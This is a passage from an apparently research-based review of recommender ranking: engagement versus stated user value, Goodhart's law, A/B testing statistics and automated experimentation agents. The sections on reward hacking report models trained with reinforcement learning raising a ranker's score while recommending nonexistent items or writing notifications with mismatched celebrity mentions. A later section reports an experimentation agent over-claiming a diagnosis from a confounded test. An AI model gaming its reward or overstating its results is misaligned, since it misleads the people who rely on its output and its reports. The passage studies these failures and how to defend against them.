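Users said engagement ranking served them at least as well as a chronological feed, except on politics. The improvement they reported was tiny compared with the effect on behaviour. In a long-running experiment at Twitter, users with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. The two measures have different scales, but a team that looked only at behaviour would have thought the ranking much more popular than users said it was.

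Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of each user's ten highest-rated posts out of about twenty, which was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. Most of the difference came from removing posts by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common. Giving users more of what they value on reflection may therefore do little for public debate. However, the simulation had few posts to choose from, and engagement ranking had selected about half of them. The participants, recruited on a crowd-working site, were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

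In September and October 2024, Epstein and colleagues asked 715 US users of X how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts in those users' feeds. Users' own rankings of the values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the rankings in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that X's algorithm promoted from among those posts. The second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though in a replication it was 0.04 for Republicans.

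Replies may explain part of this mismatch. The posts that people liked or reposted tended to express their own values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For posts they replied to, the correlation was −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. People often reply to disagree, so weighting replies heavily could fill a feed with posts the reader objects to. This is an exception to the workshop's rule of thumb, since a reply takes more effort than a like. However, replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded actions, and the researchers had value labels for only 961 actions by 149 people. They did not test whether replying caused the mismatch. Someone who values tradition may also be glad to read a post that attacks it, so a mismatch in values is weaker evidence about user value than the ratings in the Twitter study.

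Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned people to use different feeds, which neither of the other studies did. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 US users to keep either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.25) but had no significant effect on wellbeing. Switching in the other direction had no significant effect on either.

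Only about 1,200 of the participants had started on the chronological feed, so the experiment could have missed a small change in wellbeing. People who switched to the algorithmic feed did become more likely to follow conservative activists. Because a chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, it partly reflects what an algorithm recommended earlier. This makes it an imperfect baseline for users' own choices in the other two studies.

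### The case for engagement ranking

Platforms have good reason to rank by engagement. Several companies at the workshop had kept some users on a mostly chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent much less time on the service and were less likely to keep using it. In 2020, experiments with such feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of predicting engagement, because the companies' normal ranking also included quality scores and many other terms.

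Tom Cunningham, the workshop report's lead author, writes in a separate essay, *Ranking by Engagement*, that individual teams often have short-term engagement targets, but executives care most about long-term retention. Executives would generally give up a significant amount of engagement for a small increase in retention. A platform can therefore maximise predicted clicks in its ranking score and still reject a new model that raises clicks but drives people away.

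Cunningham also reports that the posts with the most engagement are often low quality, including spam, scams and misleading headlines. Platforms have increased retention further by combining engagement predictions with quality scores. When YouTube demoted videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Workshop participants mentioned engagement from people who usually disagree with each other as another useful sign of quality.

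### Asking users directly

Many platforms also ask users about individual posts. Five of the seven at the workshop were already using such surveys, although a commentary by the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes them as far from widespread in content recommendation overall. Surveys can cover a random sample of users and posts, whereas most likes and comments come from a small minority of users. But a platform can ask about only a tiny fraction of what people see, so it has to train a model to predict how users would answer about the rest.

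Predictions of users' survey answers are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its model explained about 4% of the variation. The answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. Most people will agree that a post was "worth your time", so that question barely separates good posts from excellent ones. A company can also try different wordings until the answers support a change it already wanted to make. Former employees have said that Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

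Buttons such as "see less like this" provide similar information without a survey. Few people use them, but their use correlates well with survey answers and measures of quality. Facebook trained a model to predict dislikes from negative feedback, including clicks on the X in the corner of a post. Adding its predictions to the ranking raised a "worth your time" survey measure by 3.3% and reduced the prevalence of viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10%.

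Meta reports that using its interest survey to rank Facebook Reels improved engagement, retention and satisfaction. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, describe a different survey at Meta, which asked how likely people were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. A model learned to predict the answers, and the team adjusted each video's ranking score according to the predicted probability $\hat p$ of a positive answer:

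$$\text{adjustment} = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if } \hat p > 0.76 \\ -\beta\,(0.38 - \hat p) & \text{if } \hat p < 0.38 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control the size of the boost and the penalty. Videos with uncertain predictions keep their original scores. In a 14-day A/B test, the change raised sessions per user by 0.030% (± 0.026) and likes by 0.169% (± 0.100). Reports of bad content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%. Asking users directly can therefore improve a mature engagement-based system, at least slightly and in the short run. Complaints also fell much more than sessions rose, so a team that looked only at retention would have missed most of the apparent benefit to users.

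### Whether coming back is evidence of value

Retention is arguably a better measure of user value than clicks. A misleading headline can attract clicks, but someone opening an app for the hundredth time knows roughly what to expect. In the Facebook and YouTube results, low-quality posts attracted attention at first but later reduced activity, which is consistent with this view.

Cunningham also reports that partisan posts, nudity and bad language often raise retention, and that platforms that surveyed users about such material were often disappointed to find fairly positive attitudes. This complicates the idea that platforms retain users with material they don't want. In these cases, the objection to retention has more to do with harm to other people or to the company's reputation than with the user's own preferences.

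People may also return to a service out of habit or because their friends post there. Lerman argues that researchers should measure behaviour, preferences and values separately, since exposure to an algorithm can change all three. On this view, visits could rise because the service has become more useful or because it has strengthened a habit its users would rather break.

Bakhshi and colleagues provide some evidence that whether users return is a different matter from whether they value what they watch. They tested whether adding survey answers to data on past behaviour improved predictions of who would return the next day. Answers about the intention to return raised accuracy from 78% to 83%, but answers about whether a video was worth the user's time or matched her interests made no difference. If next-day return closely tracked the value of what people watched, those answers should have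 helped.

That test is limited evidence against retention. One video is a small part of a user's experience, and a run of worthwhile videos could still affect whether they return over several months. Ranking by predicted answers to Meta's interest survey improved retention, even though a single answer to the same question did not predict a visit the next day. The intention question may also have done well partly because it identifies habitual users, who would have come back whatever they had just watched. Bakhshi and colleagues say that their results do not establish long-run effects on user value.

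A platform could check its retention metric by asking users in both groups of an A/B test how they feel about the service overall, but ranking changes rarely move such answers much. Cunningham and colleagues report typical effects on wellbeing and similar broad measures of less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. A test would need about 6,300 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01. A large platform could collect that many for its most important changes, but not for every small adjustment to the ranking weights.

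## How optimisation and gaming widen the gap

A score that tracked the true outcome in past data may stop tracking it once a team optimises the score. This is *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reworded the remark in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularised it a year later. Its best-known form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Benhalloum and colleagues listed the law among the risks of Criteo's co-occurrence score.

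Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate several ways in which the relation can fail. Three of them matter most here:

- **Selecting on error** (their term is "regressional"). The items with the highest scores tend to be items whose scores are too high.
- **Leaving the data** ("extremal"). Optimisation reaches items or slates unlike those in the records where the relation held.
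- **Gaming** ("adversarial"). Someone with other goals raises the score without adding value.

They also describe a causal variety, in which the operator's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. If the camping shop makes its videos play automatically, watch time will rise even if nobody wants to watch more.

### Picking the highest score also picks error

Suppose the value of the shop's products to a customer follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shop's score for each product equals its value plus an independent error with the same distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the expected value $V$ of an item with score $s$. When value and error both have mean 0, it is

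$$E[V \mid s] = s \times \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

where $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$ are the variances of value and error. The two are equal here, so on average half of any high score is error. The next table shows what happens when the shop picks the product with the highest score.

| Products to choose from | Expected top score | Expected value of that product | Expected value of the best product |
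|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

As the catalogue grows, the chosen product's score overstates its value by more, but that value also keeps rising. With errors like these, optimising harder never makes the outcome worse, though the gain is smaller than the scores indicate. A team that launches the winner of many noisy A/B tests faces the same problem.

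*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. In the example, the shop would halve every score. That corrects the forecast but doesn't change the ranking, so the shop still picks the same product. The correction changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a new sleeping bag with a score of 3 and an error variance of 3 has an expected value of 0.75, while an established one with a score of 2 and an error variance of 0.5 has an expected value of 1.33.

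### When very large errors are common

The result depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose the errors instead follow Student's *t* distribution with two degrees of freedom. This distribution looks similar near the centre but has heavy tails, so the chance of an error larger than $x$ falls only in proportion to $1/x^2$.

| Score | Expected value, normal error | Expected value, heavy-tailed error |
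|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 0.10 |

When the errors have heavy tails, a score of 30 almost always means a huge error, since no product is nearly that valuable. The top-scoring product of 1,000 typically scores about 27 and has an expected value of about 0.12, hardly better than a product chosen at random. The shop would do much better with a product that scored 3.

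*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error in a score follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of the true value, score and value are negatively correlated among the highest scores. If the value has the thicker tail, a very high score usually indicates a very good item.

Recommender scores are most likely to have heavy-tailed errors when they involve dividing by a small number, as with lift for products with few buyers or the correction for items the old system rarely showed. Predicted click probabilities are less prone to such errors because they cannot exceed 1.

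### Leaving the data behind

Suppose the camping shop's weekly email has always contained between one and three recommendations. If an email with $n$ recommendations raises spending by $0.12n - 0.01n^2$ euros per customer, the shop has seen gains of €0.11, €0.20 and €0.27. A straight line fits these figures well and predicts a gain of €0.99 from 12 recommendations. The actual gain would be zero, because the gain peaks at six recommendations and then falls.

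The shop could add recommendations for some time before doing any harm. A more flexible model might detect the slight curve in the data, but it could not rule out a sudden change at ten recommendations, such as customers unsubscribing.

Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall in language models. They used a large reward model, which scores answers, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to predict its choices between pairs of answers, optimised a language model against these proxies, and scored the results with the large model. That "true" score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Independent normal errors cannot produce such a fall, so either the errors had a different distribution or another mechanism was involved.

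One way to optimise against a proxy is to generate $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, the gain in the true score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The distance $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Here it compares the new policy's answers with the old one's. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

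The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level only at twice that distance. Divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$, the number of answers sampled, so if the true score peaks when choosing the top answer out of 1,000, the formula implies that it would take about 50 billion answers to lose the whole gain. Optimising a proxy can therefore improve the true outcome for a long way before it starts to make it worse. Reinforcement learning can pass the peak much more easily, because it changes the policy repeatedly and each change builds on the last, although its true score peaked higher than it did when choosing among answers.

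### Producers who respond to the weights

Creators and sellers can learn which actions a platform rewards. According to leaked Facebook documents, European political parties felt a 2018 ranking change had forced them to write more negative posts. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) models how such adaptation should affect the weights in a feed's ranking score.

Two producers compete for the top place in one user's feed. Item 1 has a higher value to the user, on reflection, than item −1. For each action $j$, such as a click or a like, the platform's prediction for item $i$ is

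$$y_j(i) = v(i) + b_j(i) + \xi_j(i) + e_j(i)$$

Here $v$ is the item's value and $b_j$ is the user's bias towards taking that action for reasons other than value. The prediction error $\xi_j$ is normal, and $e_j$ is the producer's effort to attract the action without improving the item. The platform adds up the predictions with weights $w_j$ and ranks the item with the higher total first. An action has three properties that matter:

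- *Value-faithfulness*, $VF_j$, is how much more likely the user is to take the action on the better item, before any gaming.
- *Noise*, $\sigma_j^2$, is the variance of the prediction error.
- *Strategy-robustness*, $a_j$, is how expensive the action is to game. Effort $e_j$ costs the producer $\tfrac12 a_j e_j^2$.

The user's utility is the probability that the better item ranks first. A producer's utility is the probability of ranking first minus the cost of its effort. Milli and colleagues prove that the best weights for the user are proportional to $VF_j / \sigma_j^2$, so a noisy action should get less weight even if it is a good sign of value.

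Suppose clicks have a value-faithfulness of 0.2 and a variance of 0.04, while likes have 0.6 and 0.36. Likes are three times as faithful but have nine times the variance, so clicks should get three times the weight of likes. The better item then ranks first 84% of the time, compared with 78% if the platform weights the actions by faithfulness alone.

At equilibrium, neither producer can gain by changing its effort alone. Both then put in the same effort,

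$$e_j^* = \frac{f\,w_j}{a_j}$$

where $f$ is larger when a small change in score is more likely to change the order. Effort therefore goes into actions that have a high weight and are cheap to game. If the weights in the example add up to 1, and robustness is 5 for clicks and 50 for likes, each producer raises its predicted clicks by 0.12 and its predicted likes by only 0.004.

This explains clickbait. When both producers write misleading headlines, the effects cancel out, and the better item still ranks first 84% of the time. If its producer wrote an honest headline instead, the producer would avoid an effort penalty of 0.037, but the item's chance of ranking first would drop to 76%. The producer therefore keeps writing clickbait, although both producers would be better off if neither did.

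Strategy-robustness does not affect the user's utility in this model, but producers waste less effort when the platform favours actions that are hard to game. Noise can leave producers better or worse off, because they have little reason to game a ranking that is mostly luck, or one so accurate that the better item nearly always wins.

The model understates the harm to users because it fixes each item's value. In practice, a misleading headline wastes the reader's time, and a producer who works on headlines has less time to improve the article. The model also assumes that gaming is equally hard for both producers. If it were easier for the worse producer, their efforts would not cancel out.

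The proof also omits the condition that gaming must be costly enough. If gaming cost a fifth as much in the example, each producer would spend 0.185 on it at the supposed equilibrium. The worse producer's 16% chance of ranking first is worth less than that, so that producer would do better to stop competing.

Milli and colleagues tested their weights on links shared on Facebook in 2017, using a dataset of about 70 million links. At the time, Facebook gave each emoji reaction, including "angry", five times the weight of a like. The researchers treated a "love" reaction as the standard of value and estimated the value-faithfulness of other reactions from their correlation with it. They then used each month's weights to rank the next month's links. Their weights produced more value by this standard than Facebook's weights or weights based on faithfulness alone. The top links also contained less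 misinformation and came from better-quality sites, although neither the standard nor the weights took these qualities into account. The results support the advice about noise, but they do not test the predictions about gaming, because the links already existed when the weights were applied.

### Reward hacking in generative recommenders

A generative recommender writes a code for each item it recommends, one piece at a time, much as a language model writes words. Many companies first train it to imitate users' past choices, then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores that a separate ranking model gives its recommendations. *Reward hacking* is raising such a score without improving the true outcome.

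The clearest measurements come from the Chinese retailer JD.com. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a production ranker's click predictions as the reward. They also measured how often the user's actual next item was among the top ten recommendations, and how often the model generated codes for nonexistent items.

| Training | Ranker's click score, top ten | Next item in top ten | Invalid items |
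|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.198 | 11.01% | 0.08% |
| Reward only | 0.216 | 10.39% | 0.89% |
| Reward and imitation together | 0.239 | 11.06% | 0.59% |

Training on the reward alone raised the ranker's score, but the hit rate fell and invalid items rose elevenfold. The fall in hits may not mean users would have been worse off, because their next item depended partly on what the old system showed. The rise in invalid items is a clearer sign that the recommendations got worse. Training on both the reward and past choices kept the hit rate steady and produced the highest ranker score of the three versions, but invalid items still increased. In a live test, this mixed version made no significant difference to the main engagement metrics.

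The ranker helped most in cases where the recommender had done badly. Among 50 candidates, the recommender placed the user's actual next item 15.8th on average, and the ranker placed it 15.3rd. When the recommender had put the item outside its top third, the ranker improved the item's average position from 30th to 19th. Some improvement is automatic when cases are selected this way, but a random order would have improved the average only to about 25th.

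Xu and colleagues therefore applied the reward only if the recommender had ranked the correct item low, the ranker had ranked it high, and the ranker had put items generated for other users near the bottom. The final model had a hit rate of 11.63% and 0.27% invalid items. In its own live test, it raised product page views by a statistically significant 0.43%. The tests of the mixed and selective versions ran at different times with different control groups, so their results are not directly comparable.

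Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), another JD.com team, give weaker evidence in *OxygenREC-v2*. They write that a policy can raise an offline ranker's score without recommending better items, because the ranker is unreliable on items unlike its training data, but they did not measure this happening. Their model trained on a ranker's scores did better than the model without that training on five of seven offline metrics. However, the share of cases with the user's next item in the top 512 fell from 43.24% to 43.09%, and one measure of ranking accuracy fell by 0.0012.

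The team's alternative rewards the model for generating items that users went on to choose, and it beat the ranker-trained version on six of the seven metrics. The live tests compared the new system with the one then in production, so they do not show how much of the gain came from dropping the ranker.

*PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more visible failure at Kuaishou, where language models write notifications about videos. People click more often when a notification mentions a celebrity or a specific number. The paper reports that reinforcement learning on click feedback can make such mentions more common until the text no longer matches the video, but it gives no figures for how often this happened.

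The team did measure the system it launched instead, in which a language model trained on good past notifications writes several candidates in different styles and a reward model picks one. Given two notifications for the same video, the reward model identified the one with the higher click rate about 74% of the time. In a live test, the system's notifications had a click rate 14.1% higher than those they replaced, and the number of daily users rose by 0.067%. Choosing among a few candidates still favours celebrity names and numbers, but it optimises the proxy much less strongly than reinforcement learning does. The team did not report how accurate the chosen notifications were.

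The two companies' problems have different causes. JD.com's ranker made mistakes about unfamiliar items, and a better ranker would make fewer. Kuaishou's reward model could predict clicks perfectly and still favour a notification with an invented celebrity, because people would click on it.

### Defences and where they fail

The most common defence is to limit how far the new policy can move from the old one. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking as optimising a proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than the old policy earned. They prove a minimum for the change in true reward:

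$$\text{change} \;\ge\; r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the old policy, and $g$ is the gain in the proxy. Both rewards are in units of standard deviations. The distance $\chi^2$ is zero if the two policies make the same choices equally often, and it grows quickly if the new policy favours choices that were rare under the old one.

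With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the guaranteed improvement in the true reward is 0.8 at a distance of 1, the smallest distance that allows that gain. It falls to 0.2 at a distance of 2 and to −0.4 at a distance of 5. At a distance of 5, the true reward may still have risen, but the formula no longer rules out a loss.

The guarantee does not cover choices that the old policy never made. If the camping shop never showed dry bags to tent buyers, its correlation contains no information about that recommendation. A strict limit would keep the shop from recommending a bad product it had never tried, but also from discovering that dry bags sell well. The shop also needs some measurements of the true reward to estimate the correlation.

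In the language-model experiments, Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on KL divergence worked much like stopping training early. It did not produce a better true score at any given KL distance, though they caution that other settings might give a different result. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes a more selective method from image generation, which adds a penalty only where the reward model is uncertain and gradually updates the reference policy. This leaves more room for improvement but gives little protection where the reward model is confident and wrong.

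Using several reward models helps if they make different mistakes. In the example with 1,000 products, averaging four scores with independent errors raises the expected value of the chosen product from 2.3 to 2.9. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it rises only to 2.4. Models trained on the same click logs probably share many errors, just as Dooskin's language-model judges agreed with each other far more than with the test results. A team that combines rewards for different goals, such as orders and diversity, also has to tune their weights, as Tang and colleagues point out.

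A team can also refresh the reward data by showing users some of the new policy's recommendations and retraining the reward model on their responses. This directly addresses the problem of the policy moving outside the reward model's training data, and Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more data gave better true scores. But the policy can exploit a mistake in the reward model until the next refresh, and producers can adapt to each new set of weights. Milli and colleagues note that periodic retraining may not be the best response to gaming. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) also warn in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that a policy and its evaluator can end up with the same blind spots when a team updates them together.

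New data cannot fix a reward that favours the wrong thing. New click records would show that notifications with invented celebrities attract clicks, so Kuaishou would need to check each notification against its video separately. Bie and colleagues have postponed reinforcement learning and plan to constrain the reward with content checks.

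## Choosing among many proxies by repeated A/B tests

An A/B test can evaluate a new proxy regardless of the reasoning behind it. The camping shop can take its pseudo-utility from a theory of shopping, a language model or an engineer's hunch, and a fair test will still estimate how spending changed. Many proxies fail these tests. *AgentX* (2026) describes a trial at Kuaishou in which agents built on language models combined ideas from published papers into new ranking models. Of the 180 models that finished training, 104 beat a simplified version of Kuaishou's own model on public datasets. The company chose 22 for live tests, where only five did well, and approved two for launch.

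Although Rohde criticizes shooting in the dark, he agrees that A/B testing is the "gold standard" for measuring performance. But a team that runs hundreds of tests also uses them to choose which changes to keep, which makes the results harder to interpret.

### How many users a small gain needs

The *power* of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when the true effect has a given size. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs

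$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

users, where $\sigma$ is the metric's standard deviation and $\delta$ is the difference the team wants to detect. Suppose the standard deviation equals the mean and the team wants to detect a lift of 0.05%, about the size of the gains that YouTube reports. Then $\sigma/\delta$ is 2,000 and each group needs about 63 million users. The camping shop's standard deviation is four times its mean, so it would need 16 times as many, or about a billion.

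If each user could take part in only one test, Kuaishou's 400 million daily users would be enough for three such tests at a time. Large platforms therefore put the same user in many tests at once, but two tests cannot both control the same setting. In a separate three-week trial of AgentX, reviewers rejected 268 of the agents' ideas before any coding, nearly two-thirds of them because another test already controlled the setting.

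AgentX also reduces noise by adjusting for each user's pre-test behaviour, a method called CUPED. If pre-test behaviour has a correlation of 0.7 with behaviour during the test, the adjustment roughly halves the number of users needed.

A test that is too small can also mislead a team when its result is significant. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation by Gelman and Carlin of a study with 6% power, in which significant results exaggerated the true effect 9.7 times on average and 24% of them had the wrong sign. The camping shop would have about that much power if it tested a true lift of 0.45% with 100,000 users per group, and any significant result would show a change of at least 3.5%.

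### False wins and inflated winners

Suppose a team tests a hundred useless changes a week. At the two-sided 5% level, about five will give significant results, and about half of those will look like improvements. That is about 130 false wins a year.

Most teams' changes are not all useless, so consider a more realistic case with illustrative numbers. The true effects follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation, or spread, of 0.02%. Each test has a standard error of 0.015%, about the precision of YouTube's best tests. As with a recommender's top-scoring items, the expected true effect is then a fixed share of the measured one:

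$$\frac{0.02^2}{0.02^2 + 0.015^2} = 0.64$$

A measured gain of 0.05% therefore has an expected true size of 0.032%. Statisticians call this inflation the *winner's curse*.

In this example, about 12 of every 100 changes would be significant wins, with an average measured gain of 0.042% and an average true gain of 0.027%. Only about 2% of the winners would be harmful, so the team would be right to launch them, but the sum of their measured gains would overstate their total true gain. According to *MUSE* (2025), Lee and Shen showed in 2018 how adding up only the significant experiments inflates estimates of total impact. The AgentX trial reports a cumulative gain of 0.561% in time spent in the app from eight successful changes to the main feed. If that figure is the sum of their test results, it is probably too high.

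The size of the correction depends on the spread of true effects:

| Spread of true effects | Expected true size of a measured 0.05% gain |
|---|---|
| 0.04% | 0.044% |
| 0.02% | 0.032% |
| 0.01% | 0.015% |
| 0.005% | 0.005% |

A team that has already found most of the large improvements is nearer the bottom of this table. It can keep reporting wins of 0.05% while its product improves much more slowly.

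Testing variants of one idea causes a similar problem. If an agent tests ten versions of a useless change on separate groups of users, the chance that at least one wins is 22%.

### YouTube's self-evolving system

Wang and colleagues at YouTube describe one of the most complete attempts to automate this process. An offline agent, based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes changes to the ranking model's training algorithm, architecture or reward function and screens them on stored data. Once a day, an online agent ranks the candidates, starts live tests of the best ones and stops tests that no longer look promising. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics.

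The system runs about 100 experiments a week, compared with 1 to 10 when engineers did the work by hand. Wang and colleagues do not say how many of those experiments reach live users. They put the language model's cost at about $20,000 over six months.

They report the following results for the page where people watch videos, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The YouTube-level metric covers the whole site and the surface-level metric covers one part of it, but YouTube has not published what either one measures.

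| Change | YouTube-level metric | Surface-level metric |
|---|---|---|
| New training algorithm | +0.06% [0.03, 0.09] | +0.12% [0.05, 0.19] |
| Training four times as fast | −0.01% [−0.05, 0.03] | +0.06% [−0.02, 0.13] |
| Training twice as fast again | +0.01% [−0.03, 0.05] | +0.09% [0.04, 0.15] |
| Gates added to the network | +0.06% [0.02, 0.11] | +0.14% [0.08, 0.21] |
| Gates refined | −0.02% [−0.05, 0.01] | +0.12% [0.05, 0.19] |
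| New reward function | +0.05% [0.02, 0.08] | +0.17% [0.13, 0.22] |
| Reward settings tuned | +0.05% [0.01, 0.08] | +0.21% [0.13, 0.29] |

Refining the gates raised the surface-level metric as much as the new training algorithm did, but did not raise the YouTube-level metric. The page may have drawn activity away from other parts of YouTube. A team that looked only at its own page would have counted the refinement as a clear success. The second increase in training speed had the same pattern of results, but it also saved computing time.

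The new reward function multiplies the old one by an extra factor:

$$r_{\text{new}} = \max\left(m,\; 1 - \frac{\max(0, x)}{c}\right) \times (A + B) \times C$$

YouTube has published the structure of the formula but not the signals or constants in it. The extra factor depends on a signal of whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. It starts at 1 and falls as the measurement $x$ grows, down to a minimum of $m$. If $x$ is missing, the code treats it as zero, which leaves the reward unchanged.

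To find such formulas, the agent queries the logs for patterns, such as that videos people share also have higher watch time. It compares rewards by measures such as how well the model's predictions match which videos people watch for a long time. This screening measure is itself a proxy, and a reward that favoured a useful 20-second clip would probably score badly on it and might never reach a live test.

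For the last change in the table, the online agent tuned four settings of the reward using live tests and no offline metric. In two weeks it found settings that improved both metrics, which engineers had failed to do in several months. Rohde regards optimising directly on live traffic as a variant of A/B testing. He sees some merit in it but notes that users also get the versions that perform badly. This approach also makes the north star metric the direct target of the search, so Goodhart's law applies to that metric too.

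The intervals do not account for the number of candidates the agents tried. A change with no effect would produce a YouTube-level result as strong as the tuned settings' result about once every few hundred tests, which is not very rare for a system this fast. But chance is very unlikely to explain the surface-level gain, which is about five standard errors above zero. The tuned settings therefore almost certainly changed what people did on the page, and the main uncertainty is how much the whole site gained.

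Wang and colleagues also compared the agents' improvements with all other launches on the same page over six months. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the manual launches on the YouTube-level metric and 73% on the surface-level metric. Much of the system's advantage may therefore come from producing more launches rather than much better ones.

### Other agents that test their own changes

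Kuaishou's three-week trial of AgentX shows the trade-off between quantity and quality more clearly. AgentX produced 374 ideas, of which 100 reached a live test and 10 qualified for launch. Each idea was about half as likely to succeed as an engineer's (2.7% compared with 5.1%), but each AgentX worker ran eight times as many experiments at once as an engineer and produced 3.7 times the gain in app time. If all 100 tested changes had been useless, a significance test alone would have passed only two or three, so most of the ten winners were probably real improvements.

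One of the AgentX experiments shows how an agent can draw too much from a weak result. The agent wanted to reward videos that people share, save or replay. It multiplied a relevance score $B_r$ by $1 + \beta P$, where $P$ measures these actions and $\beta$ is a fixed weight. Watch time rose by only 0.021%, which was not statistically reliable. The agent suggested that low-quality viral videos were also getting a boost, and rewrote the formula:

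$$\text{score} = B_d \times \left(1 + \beta(u)\,\max(P - \tau,\, 0)\right)$$

The new version ignores values of $P$ below a threshold $\tau$, varies the weight with how active user $u$ is, and replaces the relevance score with one based on viewing duration, $B_d$. Watch time rose by 0.071%. The agent concluded that its diagnosis was right, but it had changed three things at once. The duration score may have raised watch time by itself, since it is a much more direct proxy for the tested metric.

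*A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another Kuaishou system, which tuned a shopping recommender through five live tests in eight days. Each test used 10% of traffic, with a control group of the same size.

| Version | Time | Core sales metric | Sales across the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, first | 1 day | +1.1% [−3.4, 5.6] | −0.36% [−1.04, 0.33] |
| Agent, second | 1 day | +2.6% [0.2, 4.9] | −0.12% [−0.78, 0.55] |
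| Agent, third | 2 days | +2.9% [0.4, 5.4] | +0.64% [−0.03, 1.31] |
| Agent, fourth | 2 days | +3.3% [1.4, 5.1] | +0.31% [−0.19, 0.82] |
| Agent, fifth | 2 days | +4.8% [2.4, 7.3] | +0.19% [−0.38, 0.76] |
| Engineers, final | 14 days | +2.7% [−0.2, 5.6] | +0.40% [−0.26, 1.06] |

The core metric rises at every step, but the differences between versions may be noise. If the tests were independent and these are 95% intervals, even the gap between the first and fifth versions has an interval from about −1.4 to 8.8 points. The agent's 2.2-point lead over the engineers has an interval from −1.6 to 5.9. The fifth version very probably beat the old system on the core metric, but the tests do not establish that it beat the engineers' version. There is also no clear evidence that it raised sales across the platform.

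Other systems use live tests only at the end. *EvoRec* (Mu, Hu et al., 2026) let agents at Alibaba revise a recommender for up to 50 rounds, using offline accuracy to decide which revisions to keep. The biggest gain in a single round came from changing the method for choosing negative training examples, which is one way to change the pseudo-utility function. In a seven-day live test, the final model raised advertising revenue by 1.85% and the click rate by 1.02%. Testing only one finalist meant much less selection on live results, but a better candidate with a lower offline score would not have reached the live test.

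*RecHarness* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar process at Kuaishou. A simple statistical rule chooses what kind of change to try, based on which kinds have worked so far, and a language model writes the code. The selected model raised advertising revenue by 0.534% in a seven-day test. Exposure rose by 0.559%, so revenue per exposure was almost unchanged. If exposure means the number of ads shown, the extra revenue may have come from showing more ads rather than better ones.

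Agents mostly try routine tuning, at least when left to themselves. In *AutoRSE*, Tian, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave seven combinations of language models and agent software 12 hours to improve each of six published recommenders. Offline scores rose by 16.1% on average. Of the agents' 4,425 experiments, 59% combined several models, 26% adjusted existing settings, and only 1% changed the objective function or negative sampling. YouTube's agent made similarly cautious changes until it was instructed to balance exploration, exploitation and innovation.

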